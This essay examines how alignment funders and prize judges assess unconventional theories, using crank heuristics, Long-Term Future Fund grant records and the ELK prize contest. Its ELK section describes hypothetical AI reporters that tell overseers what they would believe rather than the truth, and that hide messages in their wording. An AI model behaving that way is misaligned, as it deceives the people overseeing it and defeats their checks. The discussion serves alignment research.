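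One test is whether an author can answer a counterexample. Wentworth recommends an exercise in which people look for holes in a plan, and its proposer must repair it or move on. A repair that covers only the case just described is a bad sign. Another test is whether the theory recovers a known result, as relativity recovered Newton's formula. A new theory of goals should give sensible answers about a thermostat or a chess program before anyone trusts it about a superintelligence.

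Even these substitutes would exclude some good ideas at an early stage. Shimi points out that Copernicus's Sun-centred system did not at first predict observations as well as the older Earth-centred one.

### Mathematical literacy

Several of Aaronson's signs show whether an author understands the mathematics at all. Some authors misread the question, for instance by mistaking a technical conjecture about computation for a claim about psychology or metaphysics. Some promise a proof in the abstract but conclude only that the method "seems to work". Others don't distinguish a claim from its proof. John Baez, a mathematical physicist, penalises similar faults in *The Crackpot Index*, a humorous scoring list for new theories of physics. It gives 10 points for each new term the author uses without properly defining it, and 10 for saying that the theory is conceptually right and only needs someone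 else to put it into equations.

One of Aaronson's most useful signs of a wrong proof is an argument that proves too much. 3SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three variables. Most computer scientists think it has no fast solution, and a proof of this would settle P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. 2SAT, the version with two variables per condition, does have a fast solution. A reader can therefore substitute 2SAT into a claimed proof that 3SAT has no fast solution. If the argument still works, it also proves something false about 2SAT, and the reader can reject it without finding the mistake.

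The same method works on an argument in prose. For example, a theory might claim that training on human approval makes a system honest. If the argument never relies on the people giving approval being hard to fool, it should also hold when they are easy to fool, but then the training would reward successful deception.

Known impossibility results can save even more time. The mathematician Underwood Dudley collected claimed methods for dividing any angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked straightedge, which Pierre Wantzel had proved impossible in 1837. Trisecting a 60-degree angle would require constructing the length x = cos 20°, which satisfies 8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0. A compass and straightedge can produce only lengths that come from whole numbers by ordinary arithmetic and repeated square roots, and no such length solves this equation. A reader who knows this can reject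 a claimed method without finding the mistake in the drawing, but alignment has few results as firm as Wantzel's.

Aaronson's last sign is that the techniques look too weak for the problem. He considered this the hardest sign to apply but often the decisive one. He imagined a friend who blindfolds you in Boston, drives you around for twenty minutes and says you are in Beijing. You may see Chinese writing, but you are probably in Chinatown, because you can't have crossed an ocean in that time. The same doubt applies to a theory that goes from a definition of cooperation to a safe superintelligence in four pages.

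Some signs of mathematical literacy no longer help readers spot bad proposals. Aaronson's list of signs that a claimed breakthrough is wrong began with authors not using TeX, the typesetting system most mathematicians use. He thought in 2008 that this caught at least 60 per cent of wrong claims, but a language model will now typeset anything in TeX. It will also supply correct standard mathematics, which an author can attach to a claim that doesn't follow from it. The reader has to find the step that takes the argument from the mathematics to real AI systems, and check whether the author has justified it.

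Even in 2008 the TeX test was wrong about David Deutsch and Lov Grover, who had both written breakthrough papers without TeX. In alignment, requiring advanced mathematics could wrongly exclude more people. Wentworth noticed that philosophers tend to move unusually quickly from a bad first idea to useful work, and some of them might do poorly on a test of mathematical skill.

### Response to criticism

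The science writer Martin Gardner gave the classic description of the crank, starting with his 1950 article *The Hermit Scientist*, which Scientific American's *Hermits and Cranks* (2002) discusses. As Skepticblog's *Martin Gardner's Signs of a Crank* (2010) presents it, cranks work in isolation from colleagues, so nobody corrects their mistakes. They also suspect that others are spying on their discoveries or conspiring to suppress them. Skeptoid (2015) adds that they tend to consider themselves geniuses.

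Baez turned similar traits into scores. An author gets 10 points for sending a theory to a stranger and asking them to keep it secret in case someone steals it, 20 for suggesting that the work deserves a Nobel prize, and 40 each for making a comparison with Galileo and for claiming that the scientific establishment is conspiring against the work. Sticking to an unsound statement despite careful correction adds only 5 points each time, although it is the item closest to what makes someone a crank.

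By contrast, Aaronson stressed that the 2008 preprint came from a serious mathematician with an interesting approach, who withdrew his claim as soon as the error came to light. Aaronson has also written publicly about errors in his own papers, in *More Wrong Things I Said in Papers* and an earlier post.

An author can reply to every objection without learning anything from it. A commenter on Aaronson's "ten signs" post recalled a claimed proof about P and NP that would also have shown that 2SAT has no fast solution. When the reviewer pointed this out, the author defended the proof by saying that one step was false for 2SAT because 2SAT has a fast solution, which was the fact that contradicted his argument.

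Politeness is a poor test too, since a language model can thank a critic and then restate the theory. A manager should look for a change in the theory, such as a withdrawn claim, a narrower conclusion or an admission that it needs another assumption. Wentworth suggested judging whether newcomers are learning by how often they switch projects, but warned that this measure would stop working if people aimed for it.

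Outsiders with sound ideas can show several of Gardner's traits for good reasons. A commenter who described himself as having one foot outside academia wrote that almost no academics answer letters from unknown people, and that without readers he couldn't find out what was wrong with his papers, so his isolation was at least partly other people's doing. Alignment researchers sometimes keep ideas private because they fear speeding up dangerous AI, and a stranger could easily mistake this secrecy for fear of theft. An author who refuses to back down may also be right.

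Zhang said rejected applicants could reapply to LTFF with a substantially stronger case, but the fund rarely gave feedback, so few would have known what to strengthen. A manager could test how an author responds to criticism by sending one specific objection.

### What takes minutes and what takes days

Some of these signs concern how the author writes and behaves, and others concern the content of the theory. The author's manner is quicker to judge, so a hurried reader may give it too much weight. Baez (1992) scored an online post promoting a book that claimed to have solved most of the mysteries of astrophysics. The post had about 92 capitalised words at 5 points each, so retyping it in lower case would have cut its score by about 460 points without improving its physics. Rejecting both relativity and quantum mechanics added only 20 points.

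The following times are rough guesses for a reader who knows the field and a grand theory of ordinary length. A newcomer would need much longer.

| Check | Manner or content | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Capital letters, insults, comparisons with Galileo | Manner | Under a minute |
| Whether the conclusion still claims what the abstract promised | Content | 5 minutes |
| Whether the author has understood the problem | Content | 10 minutes |
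| Whether the argument also "proves" something false | Content | 10 minutes to an hour |
| Whether the main cited works support the theory | Content | An hour |
| Whether the theory handles standard failure cases | Content | An hour |
| How the author answers one specific objection | Both | Half an hour, spread over a week or more |
| Whether the proof is correct and its assumptions fit real machines | Content | Days or weeks |

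All the checks except the last take three to four hours in total, about what LTFF had for an average application. Most applications don't need all of them, because the reviewer can stop if a theory fails an early content check badly enough.

The quick checks depend on knowledge that took much longer to acquire. Aaronson once spent four months proving a limit on how fast any quantum computer can solve a certain problem. Once or twice, he was later able to reject a paper without reading it because it violated that limit.

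Even experts need days to check a serious attempt. In 2010 Vinay Deolalikar claimed a proof that P and NP are different. According to Aaronson's *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong* (2010), researchers who studied the paper worked out within days why it failed. Ryan Williams argued that its approach could not separate hard problems from much easier ones, which is another form of the 2SAT objection. Neil Immerman found critical flaws in a technical part of the argument. Deolalikar later revised the proof but had not released the new draft by June 2011, according to *Quick tests for checking whether a new math result is plausible* (2011). Few unknown alignment theorists will get that much attention from experts.

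### Complete answers and productive mistakes

Shimi thinks readers who look only for flaws will miss useful research. He wouldn't bet on any current alignment proposal, but he expects progress to come from proposals that are wrong in instructive ways. He took the idea from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who envied his friend Yutaka Taniyama's gift for making mistakes "mostly in the right direction". Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem by way of a conjecture the two men later formulated.

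Shimi explains why he doubts each of seven alignment research programmes and why he wants more work on them anyway. He borrows a habit from the investor Paul Graham, who tries to imagine what great company a feeble start-up idea could grow into. But Shimi says that all the researchers he discusses understand the basic problems of alignment, so his argument offers less support for a proposal by someone who has never heard of those problems.

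Commenters asked how anyone could recognise a productive mistake in advance. One agreed that many great ideas first looked like garbage, but said that many bad ideas probably had too, and asked whether the great ones had shared any qualities visible at the time. Another objection was that a wrong idea in science can be useful by solving a different problem, while alignment researchers need to solve alignment itself.

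Richard Ngo, an AI researcher and Manifund regrantor, argues that someone who has made a breakthrough on a hard scientific problem can usually explain the key insight so that listeners see it would be important if true, even if they don't yet believe it. Einstein, for example, could say that gravity is equivalent to acceleration. Ngo wants anyone proposing an alignment theory to state which part solves the hard part of the problem, or to say openly that the theory would help only if alignment turns out to be fairly easy. He thinks the pressures that make AI systems more generally intelligent also tend to give them the wrong goals, so someone who keeps adjusting a proposal without a powerful new insight is more likely to lose sight of the flaw than to remove it.

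Ngo gave counterexamples to his own rule. When Alan Turing first described his abstract computing machine, a reasonable listener might have wondered whether it was an important idea or a complicated mess. Physicists at first saw quantisation, the basis of quantum mechanics, as a trick to make their equations work. One critic added that engineers achieved spaceflight by improving many components, without any special insight. Shimi objected that insights look far more compelling in hindsight, and that applying Ngo's rule early would eliminate the mistakes that develop into breakthroughs.

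Ngo and Shimi nearly agreed when Ngo said his concern might be mostly about communication. Readers often can't tell whether an author claims an insight big enough to solve alignment, or has made little progress and is offering the best direction found so far. Ngo would be content if many authors said they had meant only the more modest claim. Shimi replied that he too was fairly suspicious of people who said they had found a path to alignment.

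An applicant who claims to have solved alignment should be able to tell a fund manager what insight solves it. If the applicant claims only to have a promising direction, the manager can ask what a few months of work would teach other researchers even if the theory turned out to be wrong.

### Whether the rules work

All of these rules come from experience. Aaronson called his signs heuristics that had worked for him, and warned that a paper can fail some of them and be right, or pass all ten and be wrong. Baez became good at spotting crackpots by moderating a physics newsgroup, according to the introduction to *A Simple Method for Rating Potentially Revolutionary Contributions to Physics*, a reprint of his index. According to Wikipedia's *Crackpot index*, he did not propose the index as a serious method.

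In *A Measure for Crackpots*, Gruenberger (1964) drew up a 13-item checklist that included public verifiability, predictability and humility. He applied it to recognised scientists, widely discredited crackpots, and advocates of extrasensory perception, whose status he considered open to debate. He concluded that a theory's merits could be scored numerically. But he knew the reputations of the scientists and the crackpots before he scored them, so a gap between their scores shows only that the checklist agrees with those reputations, not that it would give a high score to a good theorist nobody has heard of.

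Experienced readers can also disagree about whether a paper shows a given sign. In 2002 three computer scientists published a fast method for telling whether a number is prime. Aaronson and a commenter disagreed about the paper even though both already knew it was right. The commenter said it failed three of Aaronson's tests, because it lacked a new idea, didn't build on earlier work and used techniques that looked too weak. Aaronson had seen a big new idea in it, a reason nobody had thought of it before, and a basis in serious results from number theory.

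Aaronson pointed out that in mathematics the truth comes out sooner or later, so a reader eventually learns whether a quick judgement was correct. Even so, Gwern found little beyond anecdotes about how often published proofs are wrong (*Mathematical mistake/error-rates limit our understanding of rare risks*). Alignment funders get much less feedback than mathematicians, since they may never learn that a theory they rejected was valuable.

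A proper test would give readers a set of old theories with the authors' names removed, including some that proved right, and compare the readers' verdicts with how the theories turned out. If 1 per cent of theories were valuable, researchers would need about 2,000 to get 20 valuable ones. Even then, if readers passed 16 of those 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their true pass rate would run from 56 to 94 per cent. The researchers would also have to agree on which alignment theories were valuable, and Wentworth and Hubinger disagreed even about the most common ones.

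## What funders wrote about unconventional theorists, and what followed

Without such a test, grant records are useful evidence of how experienced readers judge unusual theories. Between 2019 and 2021, LTFF's managers published their reasons for individual grants, often including their doubts, and enough time has passed to ask what came of some of those grants.

An early round of grants drew the most public argument. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) payout report lists 21 grants worth $875,150. The managers received about 100 applications and recommended 23 grants, two of which private donors funded instead. The manager most enthusiastic about a grant usually wrote its entry, so the report mostly gives the strongest supporter's case for each grant.

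### Three theorists and one manager

Alex Zhu, one of the fund's five managers at the time, recommended $30,000 each for three people doing what he called deconfusion research, which is meant to turn vague ideas about AI into concepts clear enough to reason with.

Nikhil Kunapuli wanted to learn from biology how a system can try new things without causing a disaster and cope with conditions it has never met. He pointed out in his application that most mutations neither kill the organism nor wreck its ecosystem, although both are enormously complex. He had spent a summer at an institute for complex systems and six months helping to run an AI hardware start-up.

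Anand Srinivasan hoped to let researchers prove, from an AI system's design and training, what it can and can't represent internally. Zhu's example was AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. It can only "think" about patterns on the board and sequences of moves, so it can't represent a plan to seize power. Researchers make such judgements by intuition, and Zhu worried that commercial competition would tempt them to judge their own systems safe.

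David Girardo was using theoretical neuroscience and several branches of advanced mathematics to look for the basic concepts needed to represent layers of abstraction. Zhu's whole case for him is five sentences long.

Zhu did not claim in any of the three entries that the applicant could solve alignment, so these were not grand theories in the full sense. But each project drew on ideas from outside mainstream AI research, and Zhu cited no earlier alignment results by any of the applicants. His reasons each time were that the research direction was promising ("very promising" for Girardo) and that he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with the applicant. He added that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation known for theoretical work on alignment, would assess the projects' quality. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen of MIRI had also recommended funding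 Girardo.

Learning from someone in conversation is better evidence about the person than about the theory, since people with mistaken theories can still teach others a lot. Zhu didn't say what he had learned. One example from each applicant would have let other readers judge whether the insights mattered.

The promised assessment could have made up for this, but LTFF set no date for it and didn't say what would count as good work. MIRI was also close to the fund, which gave it $50,000 in the same round, and a MIRI researcher had already vouched for Girardo.

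Zhu disclosed that he and Srinivasan had co-founded a business software company, where Srinivasan was chief technology officer and managed six engineers for two years. That history gave Zhu a reason to be partial. Managers were supposed to abstain from scoring an application if they had a conflict of interest, but the entry doesn't say whether he abstained. His two years of working with Srinivasan were also probably the best evidence he had about any of the three. In the discussion under the Long-Term Future Fund's announcement of the round, a manager wrote that working on a problem with someone for a few hours reveals more than an interview, in which the applicant is trying to impress.

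By 2021, LTFF was publishing recusal notes. That year it gave Adam Shimi, who argued for productive mistakes, $60,000 for independent research. Evan Hubinger, a guest manager who mentored Shimi for about an hour a week, took no part in the vote or the final discussion.

The 2019 voting rules may have helped Zhu make his grants. Habryka said the managers first scored every application from −5 to +5, discussed those with at least one supporter and then revised their scores. He thought this produced too many grants that everyone found vaguely good and nobody was strongly excited about. The managers therefore tried a second method, which let each of them allocate 15 per cent of the budget alone unless a colleague vetoed a grant. Fifteen per cent of the $923,150 they recommended is about $138,000, enough to fund all three theorists. LTFF didn't say whether Zhu used his share for them. Habryka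 said the two methods gave almost the same list, with one grant added and one dropped.

### What the public argued about

The announcement drew more than 180 comments, but few were about Zhu's theorists. One commenter read through the thread and listed the grants that still concerned several people: $28,000 to give mathematics olympiad contestants copies of a Harry Potter fan-fiction novel about scientific reasoning, $70,000 for a forecasting website, and two grants totalling $40,000 to people without a specific project. Kunapuli's grant got one sceptical mention in a long list of complaints. Someone else briefly approved of Zhu's grants as a way to let promising newcomers try something. Another commenter recalled a complaint that managers shouldn't fund their friends, but didn't know which grant it was about.

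Anyone can have an opinion about handing out a novel, but very few people can judge a project that combines category theory with neuroscience, so public scrutiny was least useful for the grants that most needed a second opinion. A supporter of the fund accused some critics of "bikeshedding", or arguing over trivial matters because they are easy to understand.

The argument over the novel raised a question that also applies to theories. One critic said that effective altruism promises evidence and careful analysis, and that this grant had neither. Habryka answered that grantmakers should fund what they believe will do the most good, even when their evidence is hard to convey, and then put serious effort into explaining their reasons and looking for counterarguments. His own entry on the novel was among the longest he wrote for the round. Zhu also relied on evidence that was hard to convey,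 but he explained much less of it, perhaps because he had less time.

In another exchange, commenters debated strangeness itself, without offering data. After someone mocked several grants in a few lines, a commenter conceded that the tone was rude but thought the point had value, because a funder whose choices look absurd from outside should be very sure of its reasoning. Someone replied that strangeness is poor evidence for or against a project doing good, but affects more than anything else whether the large funders in effective altruism will pay for it. Someone else defended the instinct to distrust odd ideas, saying it protects people from cults and manipulators even when they can't say what is wrong.

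### Why strangers found it harder

Habryka said the fund had turned down some plans that seemed good because its managers didn't have time to assess the applicant. He thought this probably explained why so many grants had gone to people the managers already had some contact with. He also rejected applications whose goals or methods he couldn't understand, and very ambitious plans that devoted few resources to their aims. The fund could easily reject an unknown applicant's grand theory for all of these reasons.

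He estimated that vetting a stranger properly took at least five extra hours, and often ten, to interview them, contact references and examine their case. Without that work, he expected the average grant to do more harm than good. Vetting 50 strangers would therefore take 250 to 500 hours, compared with the roughly 80 hours he said the board had already spent on overhead for the round.

One commenter suggested that managers without time to vet people should judge proposals blind, on quality alone. Habryka objected that most plans take considerable skill to carry out, and an application alone is little evidence of whether the applicant has it. The objection is weaker for a finished theory, because the skill should be visible in the text. But most of the theorists in these records were asking for money to develop a theory they had only begun.

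Applicants didn't need to know a manager personally. Habryka had never dealt directly with about 6 of the 14 grantees he wrote about. He relied on mutual contacts, references from people whose judgement he trusted, and what applicants had written in public discussions. An outsider can build a record of public writing without a degree or an introduction, although it takes time.

Habryka also offered to give unsuccessful applicants public feedback if they asked for it in the thread. Jeffrey Ladish had applied for five months' funding to study whether a project to preserve knowledge and skills could help civilisation recover from a collapse. Habryka listed five questions behind his doubts and said that good answers to some of them could change his mind. Ladish answered each one. He later reported that a couple of months of research had led him to conclude that most plausible collapses would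 be temporary and that only governments could do much to speed up recovery. He lacked the skills for a project on that scale, so he moved to other work.

Ladish had proposed a study, not a theory of alignment, but his case shows that funders can learn a lot about an applicant by raising a specific objection. Habryka's opinion of him rose after they talked, and within a few months Ladish had narrowed his claim and dropped the project. Other applicants defended their plans. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute replied point by point and suggested that LTFF send proposals on unfamiliar subjects to outside reviewers.

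### Funding a person while doubting the theory

Habryka funded Alex Turner in April 2019 for quite different reasons from those for funding Zhu. Turner was a third-year doctoral student in computer science who worked on impact measures, rules meant to stop an AI system from changing the world more than its task requires. He wanted an equation that would make a machine built to produce paperclips stop at a few thousand. His proposal penalises a system for actions that change how well it could achieve other goals, and he believed it went a long way towards solving the problem.

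Habryka thought impact measures were very unlikely to bring much progress on what he considered the core problems of alignment, and several researchers he had asked agreed. He still recommended a $30,000 grant for Turner, and asked readers to take it as an endorsement of how Turner worked, not of what he was working on.

Turner had read many mathematics textbooks and reviewed them on LessWrong, a forum where researchers post much of their alignment work. He had asked early on what he should study, and had started on open problems before finishing the usual reading. He had also explained his ideas clearly, invited criticism and soon made new contributions, including joint work with the safety team at DeepMind, an AI company.

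A manager can check all of this without first deciding whether the theory is right. Some of it would be easy to imitate, since anyone can post textbook reviews or ask for feedback. Habryka's entry also doesn't include an example of Turner changing his mind after criticism.

Besides Turner's conduct, Habryka considered the opinions of other researchers he trusted. He wrote that he probably wouldn't have recommended the grant, or would have recommended less, if they hadn't been excited about the work. Without their support, he would have worried that the work might draw attention away from better approaches and bring dubious philosophical assumptions into the field. He said he spent too little time on alignment research to put much weight on his own view.

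The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) payout report shows how Habryka's opinion changed. LTFF gave Turner a second $30,000 in September 2020 to study when and why AI designs would seek power over their environment. Habryka still had doubts about the approach, but he had become more confident that Turner understood its philosophical problems and more open to the possibility that it would yield something interesting. He also praised Turner's effort to explain his ideas. He now counted other people's scepticism partly in the work's favour, reasoning that if Turner didn't pursue a promising but unpopular approach, probably nobody else would.

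Turner received a third grant of $30,000 in 2021. Habryka did little new investigation this time because he had already examined two applications closely, but he cited further references and Turner's help to other promising researchers.

Turner received $90,000 in total, as much as Zhu's three theorists combined, but LTFF paid it in three parts and could have stopped after either of the first two. By the second decision, Habryka had more than a year of new work to judge, although each renewal also relied more on earlier judgements.

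### Vanessa Kosoy: a theory the manager hadn't fully understood

In 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund gave Vanessa Kosoy $100,000 to work on a mathematical theory of general AI and its alignment. She started from learning theory, which studies what a system can learn from experience and how fast. According to the fund's *November 2020* (2020) payout report, hers was the largest of the ten grants in the regular round, at about 28 per cent of the money.

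Habryka admitted that he hadn't had the chance to fully understand her research programme. He relied mainly on strongly positive references from researchers at MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and from a few independent researchers. Almost all of them thought the programme was worth pursuing and wanted her to get the money, though not all considered it the most promising direction in the field. Habryka said he was more excited about this grant than any other in that round.

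He had also found parts of Kosoy's earlier research useful himself, and he admired her critiques of other people's work. She had written dozens of posts and hundreds of comments on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research.

When a manager can't follow an applicant's theory, the applicant's critiques of other work are a useful test, because the manager may well understand that work. Someone who repeatedly finds real flaws in familiar proposals probably has good judgement. This is better evidence for their own theory than fluent notation, though it doesn't prove the theory sound.

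Habryka gave a similar reason for backing David Manheim, a policy researcher who received $80,000 in 2021 for a group project on the structure of AI risk. Habryka first recommended funding Manheim in 2019 because he trusted Manheim's judgement, though the project didn't excite him. He said he probably wouldn't have supported that grant if Manheim hadn't reasoned openly online, where others could respond.

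Funders with far more money also have to take shortcuts. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz said he had spent well over the required hours evaluating applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024 and 2025, but couldn't seriously investigate every one that looked exciting and had to rely heavily on heuristics.

### John Wentworth: backing a record of earlier work

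In 2021, LTFF gave John Wentworth, who had no institutional backing, $35,000 to test the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that the concepts people use pick out real features of the world, so many other learning systems would arrive at similar ones. If so, a trained AI system might already contain something close to the human concept of what people value, which would make it easier to align. Other researchers have since disputed the hypothesis on technical grounds.

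Hubinger, who wrote the recommendation, found the theory itself very exciting, unlike Habryka with Turner's. He thought the project would show how AI models are likely to use abstractions, though he didn't expect it to change his mind much about whether alignment might come easily. Four of the six managers gave the application the highest possible score, one gave a lower score and one didn't score it.

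Hubinger would have supported Wentworth even if he had not liked the project. He argued that researchers who have done good work should have "a sort of tenure", so that they feel free to pursue ideas that others doubt. Two MIRI researchers, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, also thought highly of Wentworth's work, and Hubinger considered MIRI's researchers good judges of that kind of theory.

Tenure of this kind protects unconventional ideas only when they come from people the fund already respects. By 2021, LTFF already credited Wentworth with a huge amount of work that had influenced leading researchers, so his grant is weak evidence of how the managers would have treated the same proposal from someone they had never heard of.

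### A small grant to someone unknown

Marc-Everin Carauleanu applied in the same round as Wentworth, asking for $2,491 to write a paper or blog post on what alignment researchers could learn from the evolution of altruism. Hubinger said Carauleanu was "pretty unknown to all of us" and seemed to have little record in AI safety.

Hubinger's first reason for funding Carauleanu was the proposal to study how evolution led people to care about one another. Hubinger thought this question was important because evolution is the only known unintelligent process that has produced human-level intelligence, and he thought choosing it showed good research taste. He then talked to Carauleanu, whose collaborator he already knew a little, and thought both were clever and serious about the long-term future. He also set a slightly lower bar because the grant was small, though he said this wasn't a major factor.

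In April 2019 LTFF's minimum grant was $10,000, and Habryka said it had rejected some applicants partly because they asked for less. He guessed that each grant cost about $2,000 to administer. At that rate, administering Carauleanu's grant would have cost nearly as much as the grant itself. The grant may still have been worthwhile, because a paper from him would give the managers something to judge if he applied again.

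| Grantee and sum | Manager's own view of the theory | Other opinions cited |
|---|---|---|
| Kunapuli, $30,000 (2019) | Promising | MIRI to assess later |
| Srinivasan, $30,000 (2019) | Promising | MIRI to assess later |
| Girardo, $30,000 (2019) | Very promising | One MIRI researcher; MIRI to assess later |
| Turner, $90,000 (2019–2021) | Doubtful, less so by 2020 | Several alignment researchers |
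| Kosoy, $100,000 (2020) | Important, but not fully understood | Researchers at MIRI, in Oxford and working independently |
| Wentworth, $35,000 (2021) | Very exciting | Two MIRI researchers |
| Carauleanu, $2,491 (2021) | Very exciting | None |

The two theorists who received the most money were the ones whose theories the recommending manager either doubted or hadn't fully understood. In both cases, the manager relied on other specialists' opinions and the applicant's public record. An outsider whose work no specialist has read has no such opinions to offer, however good the theory is.

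LTFF also kept turning to the same specialists. It named MIRI's researchers as referees or future assessors for five of the seven theorists, and Hubinger worked at MIRI himself. MIRI's researchers were an obvious choice because few others studied such questions, but if they shared a blind spot, extra references from them would not have corrected it.

### What came of the grants

LTFF had little time to follow up on grants. When a commenter asked in 2019 what success would look like for each grant, Habryka said he expected to examine past results mainly when grantees applied again. He thought those reviews would be more careful because a new funding decision depended on them.

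Tegan McCaslin received $30,000 in April 2019 for independent research on AI forecasting and strategy, and applied for a third grant in the 2021 round. Daniel Eth had read her report comparing the brains of birds and primates, and skimmed a draft comparing biological evolution with the training of AI systems. He judged the questions important and neglected. He thought her evidence largely supported her conclusions but was too sparse to justify strong ones. LTFF gave her $80,401.

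Eth also said that researchers who work independently for a long time may drift from the problems their field cares about, get too little feedback to improve, or produce good work that hardly anyone notices. He thought McCaslin had avoided the first of these risks, and advised her to share more unfinished work.

Kunapuli, Srinivasan and Girardo are not among the named grantees of the November 2020 or May 2021 rounds. That doesn't mean their research failed, since they may have found other money, taken jobs or decided to work on something else. But if LTFF mainly examined results when people reapplied, it had no occasion to examine theirs in those two rounds. MIRI's assessments would have been the obvious substitute, but LTFF hadn't promised to publish them.

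One commenter tried to measure the success of LTFF's April 2019 round by counting the grants that individual donors and larger funders would probably have missed, and put 20 of the 23 recommendations in that group. The count shows that LTFF found unusual projects, but a worthless theory that nobody else would fund counts as much as a valuable one. The commenter acknowledged that the fund's results still needed evaluating.

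Turner's renewals show that Habryka and several other researchers continued to find his work useful. Harms (2026), in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, announced prizes for research on corrigibility (an AI system's willingness to accept correction). He named Wentworth among seven major contributors he had deliberately passed over, because he preferred to spend a modest sum on people who were less established and clearly working on the subject now. His list is good evidence of Wentworth's standing among alignment researchers, but it doesn't show that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true.

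Most of the people who judged these results had ties to the funders. Harms makes grants through Habryka's platform, Lightcone Commons. Nuño Sempere published a review of LTFF's 2018 and 2019 grantees in June 2021. The fund had given him $41,337 in November 2020 for research on forecasting and on when philanthropists should spend their money. Part of that research was with Ozzie Gooen, who had received $70,000 from the fund in April 2019 and was a guest manager there by 2021.

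Others have gone from receiving grants to making them. Richard Ngo, now a Manifund regrantor, received up to $150,000 from LTFF in 2020 for a doctorate. Linchuan Zhang was a new researcher at Rethink Priorities when LTFF gave that organisation $70,000 in 2021, and he later became a fund manager. In a small field, the people who understand the work best will often have such connections. They are also likely to agree on what good work looks like, so their praise is weak evidence that a theory would convince someone who started from different assumptions.

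The sample is too small to compare Zhu's way of choosing theorists with Habryka's. If an impartial judge counted three of the first six theorists in the table as successes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate would run from 12 to 88 per cent. Hindsight also distorts the comparison, since Turner, Wentworth and Kosoy attract attention today partly because their work became well known.

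We can't tell from these reports how often LTFF rejected a good theory. Ladish is a rare rejected applicant whose later thinking is on record, and only because he went back to the thread to report it. A fund could estimate how often it rejects good theories by picking 20 rejected ones at random a few years later and having specialists from outside its circle reassess them. At Habryka's figure of five to ten hours per theory, this would take 100 to 200 hours.

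## Proposals judged in public: prize contests and detailed critiques

LTFF's payout reports explain why the fund paid for some theories, but mostly leave out the ones it rejected. Prize contests and public reviews give a fuller record. Strangers could enter the contests, the judges published many of their objections, and some authors answered their critics.

### The ELK prize

In January and February 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for ways of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI system to report honestly what it knows. ARC was about a year old and consisted of two researchers, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu. According to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, the contest was mostly a way to find people ARC might hire.

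ARC's running example was an AI system that controls the defences of a vault with a diamond in it. Its predictor works out what will happen after each possible action and what the camera will show. Its reporter answers people's questions about what is going on. People train the reporter on cases where they can tell whether the diamond is safe.

Two kinds of reporter could give perfect answers in this training. A "direct translator" reports what the predictor knows, while a "human simulator" reports what a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers differ only when the camera misleads people, for instance when a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. The translator then reports that the diamond is gone, and the simulator reports that it is safe. Training can't correct the simulator, because the trick also fools the people who mark its answers. Astral Codex Ten's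 *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a hypothetical chatbot with the same fault. When asked for a superintelligent insight, it replies that the questioner's outgroup causes all problems, because that is what the questioner is most likely to believe.

Entrants had to describe a training method that would produce the translator. ARC then looked for a counterexample, a possible world in which the method would produce the simulator instead. The counterexample didn't have to be likely, and a single one ruled out the method as a solution. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed nine features that a method had to cope with. For example, translating might take vastly more computation than simulating a person, and after a theft there might be no action that would reveal anything wrong.

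ARC's contest offered $5,000 for any method that survived all the counterexamples ARC had already listed, even if ARC could then think of a new one. It reserved $50,000 for an idea ARC had not considered that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. The contest therefore paid for something close to Shimi's productive mistakes, with a rule for recognising them.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, it awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. About one proposal in six won a full prize, and none won $50,000. ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the entries, but most explored approaches it had already considered, and they were more similar to each other than it had expected. ARC's list of winning ideas contains 29 credits, and 16 of them are for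 the same idea.

That idea was to reward the reporter for being useful to a second AI system. The second system might try to guess the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers. Honest answers should help it, because they contain information that the camera footage doesn't.

ARC's first counterexample was that the reporter could hide messages in its wording. A reporter with sixteen ways to phrase "yes" can encode four bits of information per answer while still giving people the answer they expect. Proposals that failed against this counterexample got only an honourable mention. Better ones allowed few possible answers, or required all the answers to be consistent. To defeat those, ARC had to imagine a reporter that chooses among the many consistent false stories that match the footage, and encodes its message in that choice. ARC wasn't sure a reporter could always do this efficiently.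 It counted the counterexample as an extra pessimistic assumption and gave these entrants prizes.

Sam Marks won with a different idea, which was to penalise a reporter during training if its answers jump when the predictor's internal state has barely changed. Suppose a thief repeatedly tries to put up a screen showing a fake picture, halving the time it takes with each attempt. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two camera frames. The thief's actions have hardly changed since the ninth attempt, but the simulator's answer switches from "stolen" to "safe", while the translator's stays the same. ARC objected that the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, in which case adding the word "not" would barely change its internal state but would describe a very different world.

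Other winners proposed training a series of reporters for gradually more powerful predictors. The first predictor would be so simple that honest translation would be the easiest way to answer, and each later reporter would need only a small adjustment. ARC compared this to a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early will stay honest. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that adopts an entirely new way of representing the world. The reporter then needs a new part, and a simulator may be simpler to add than a translator.

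ARC didn't say how many winners were newcomers. Some were already known in the field, such as Abram Demski of MIRI. Another prizewinner wrote in the discussion under *Prizes for ELK proposals* that they had been on LessWrong for about a month, and that the award made them want to try harder. Holden Karnofsky spent 20 to 30 hours on the problem and would have won $15,000 if he had been eligible. He had never written machine-learning code or worked through a textbook on the subject, so the problem seems to have needed little specialist training, but he was hardly an outsider because he had funded alignment research for years.

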